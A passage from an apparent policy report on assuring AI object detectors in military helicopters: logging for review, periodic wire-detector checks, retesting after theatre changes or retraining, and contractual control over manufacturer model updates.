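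Monitoring requires raw video, the model version, the confidence scores, the state of the runtime monitor and the operator's response to each mark. A thermal camera with 640 by 512 pixels, two bytes per pixel and 30 frames a second produces about 71 gigabytes an hour before compression. Saving only the clips that contain marks would reduce storage, but reviewers also need a random sample of unmarked video to find objects that the detector missed.

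A unit can regularly check its wire detectors by flying past a surveyed wire near the home airfield. If each of 30 helicopters does this once a week, the unit gets about 130 results a month. If the usual miss rate is 1 percent, misses are independent, and four or more in a month trigger an investigation, chance alone will trigger one in about 4 percent of months. If the miss rate rises to 3 percent, an investigation will be triggered in about 55 percent of months, so the unit would usually notice the change within two or three months. The check can reveal a worn camera or a bad update, but it can't show how well the detector finds other wires.

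Moving a unit to a new theatre may require new tests even if nobody changes the model. The table lists a reasonable minimum set of tests for a move from desert to snowy forest.

| Change | Tests to repeat | Evidence that may carry over |
|---|---|---|
| New theatre, same model | Misses and false alerts at new sites, in measured snow and fog | Checks of the model on the flight processor; display readability |
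| Model retrained on local images | All of the above, plus old test scenes, confidence scores, runtime monitor limits and output on the flight processor | Camera and vibration tests |
| New target classes | All of the tests for retraining, plus confusion with friendly and civilian vehicles; legal review where the detector is part of a weapon | Wire tests, if a separate unchanged model finds the wires |
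| New camera | Nearly everything, including detection range and crew trials | Hazard analysis, after a check that it still applies |

Old test scenes belong in the list because a model that learns to find trucks in snow may get worse at finding them in dust. If the unit is likely to return to the desert, the authority could approve two fixed versions and require the display to show which one is running. The authority would then have to guard against crews loading the wrong version, but each version would have its own evidence.

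Directive 3000.09 requires a new senior review of an approved autonomous weapon if its algorithms, targets or environment change so substantially that they fall outside the original approval. The counter-drone memorandum rules out a second weapons safety review of the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change" creates a new risk. Retraining a model leaves the camera, processor and display unchanged, so a hurried programme could describe the retrained system as the same configuration. Authorities should decide in advance to treat any change to the model's weights as a new configuration and to scale the retest to what has changed.

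The manufacturer often does the retraining, so the contract should cover it too. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. For a detector, the contract should also require the manufacturer to give the authority the new model before installation, a record of the images added and enough time to rerun the old tests.
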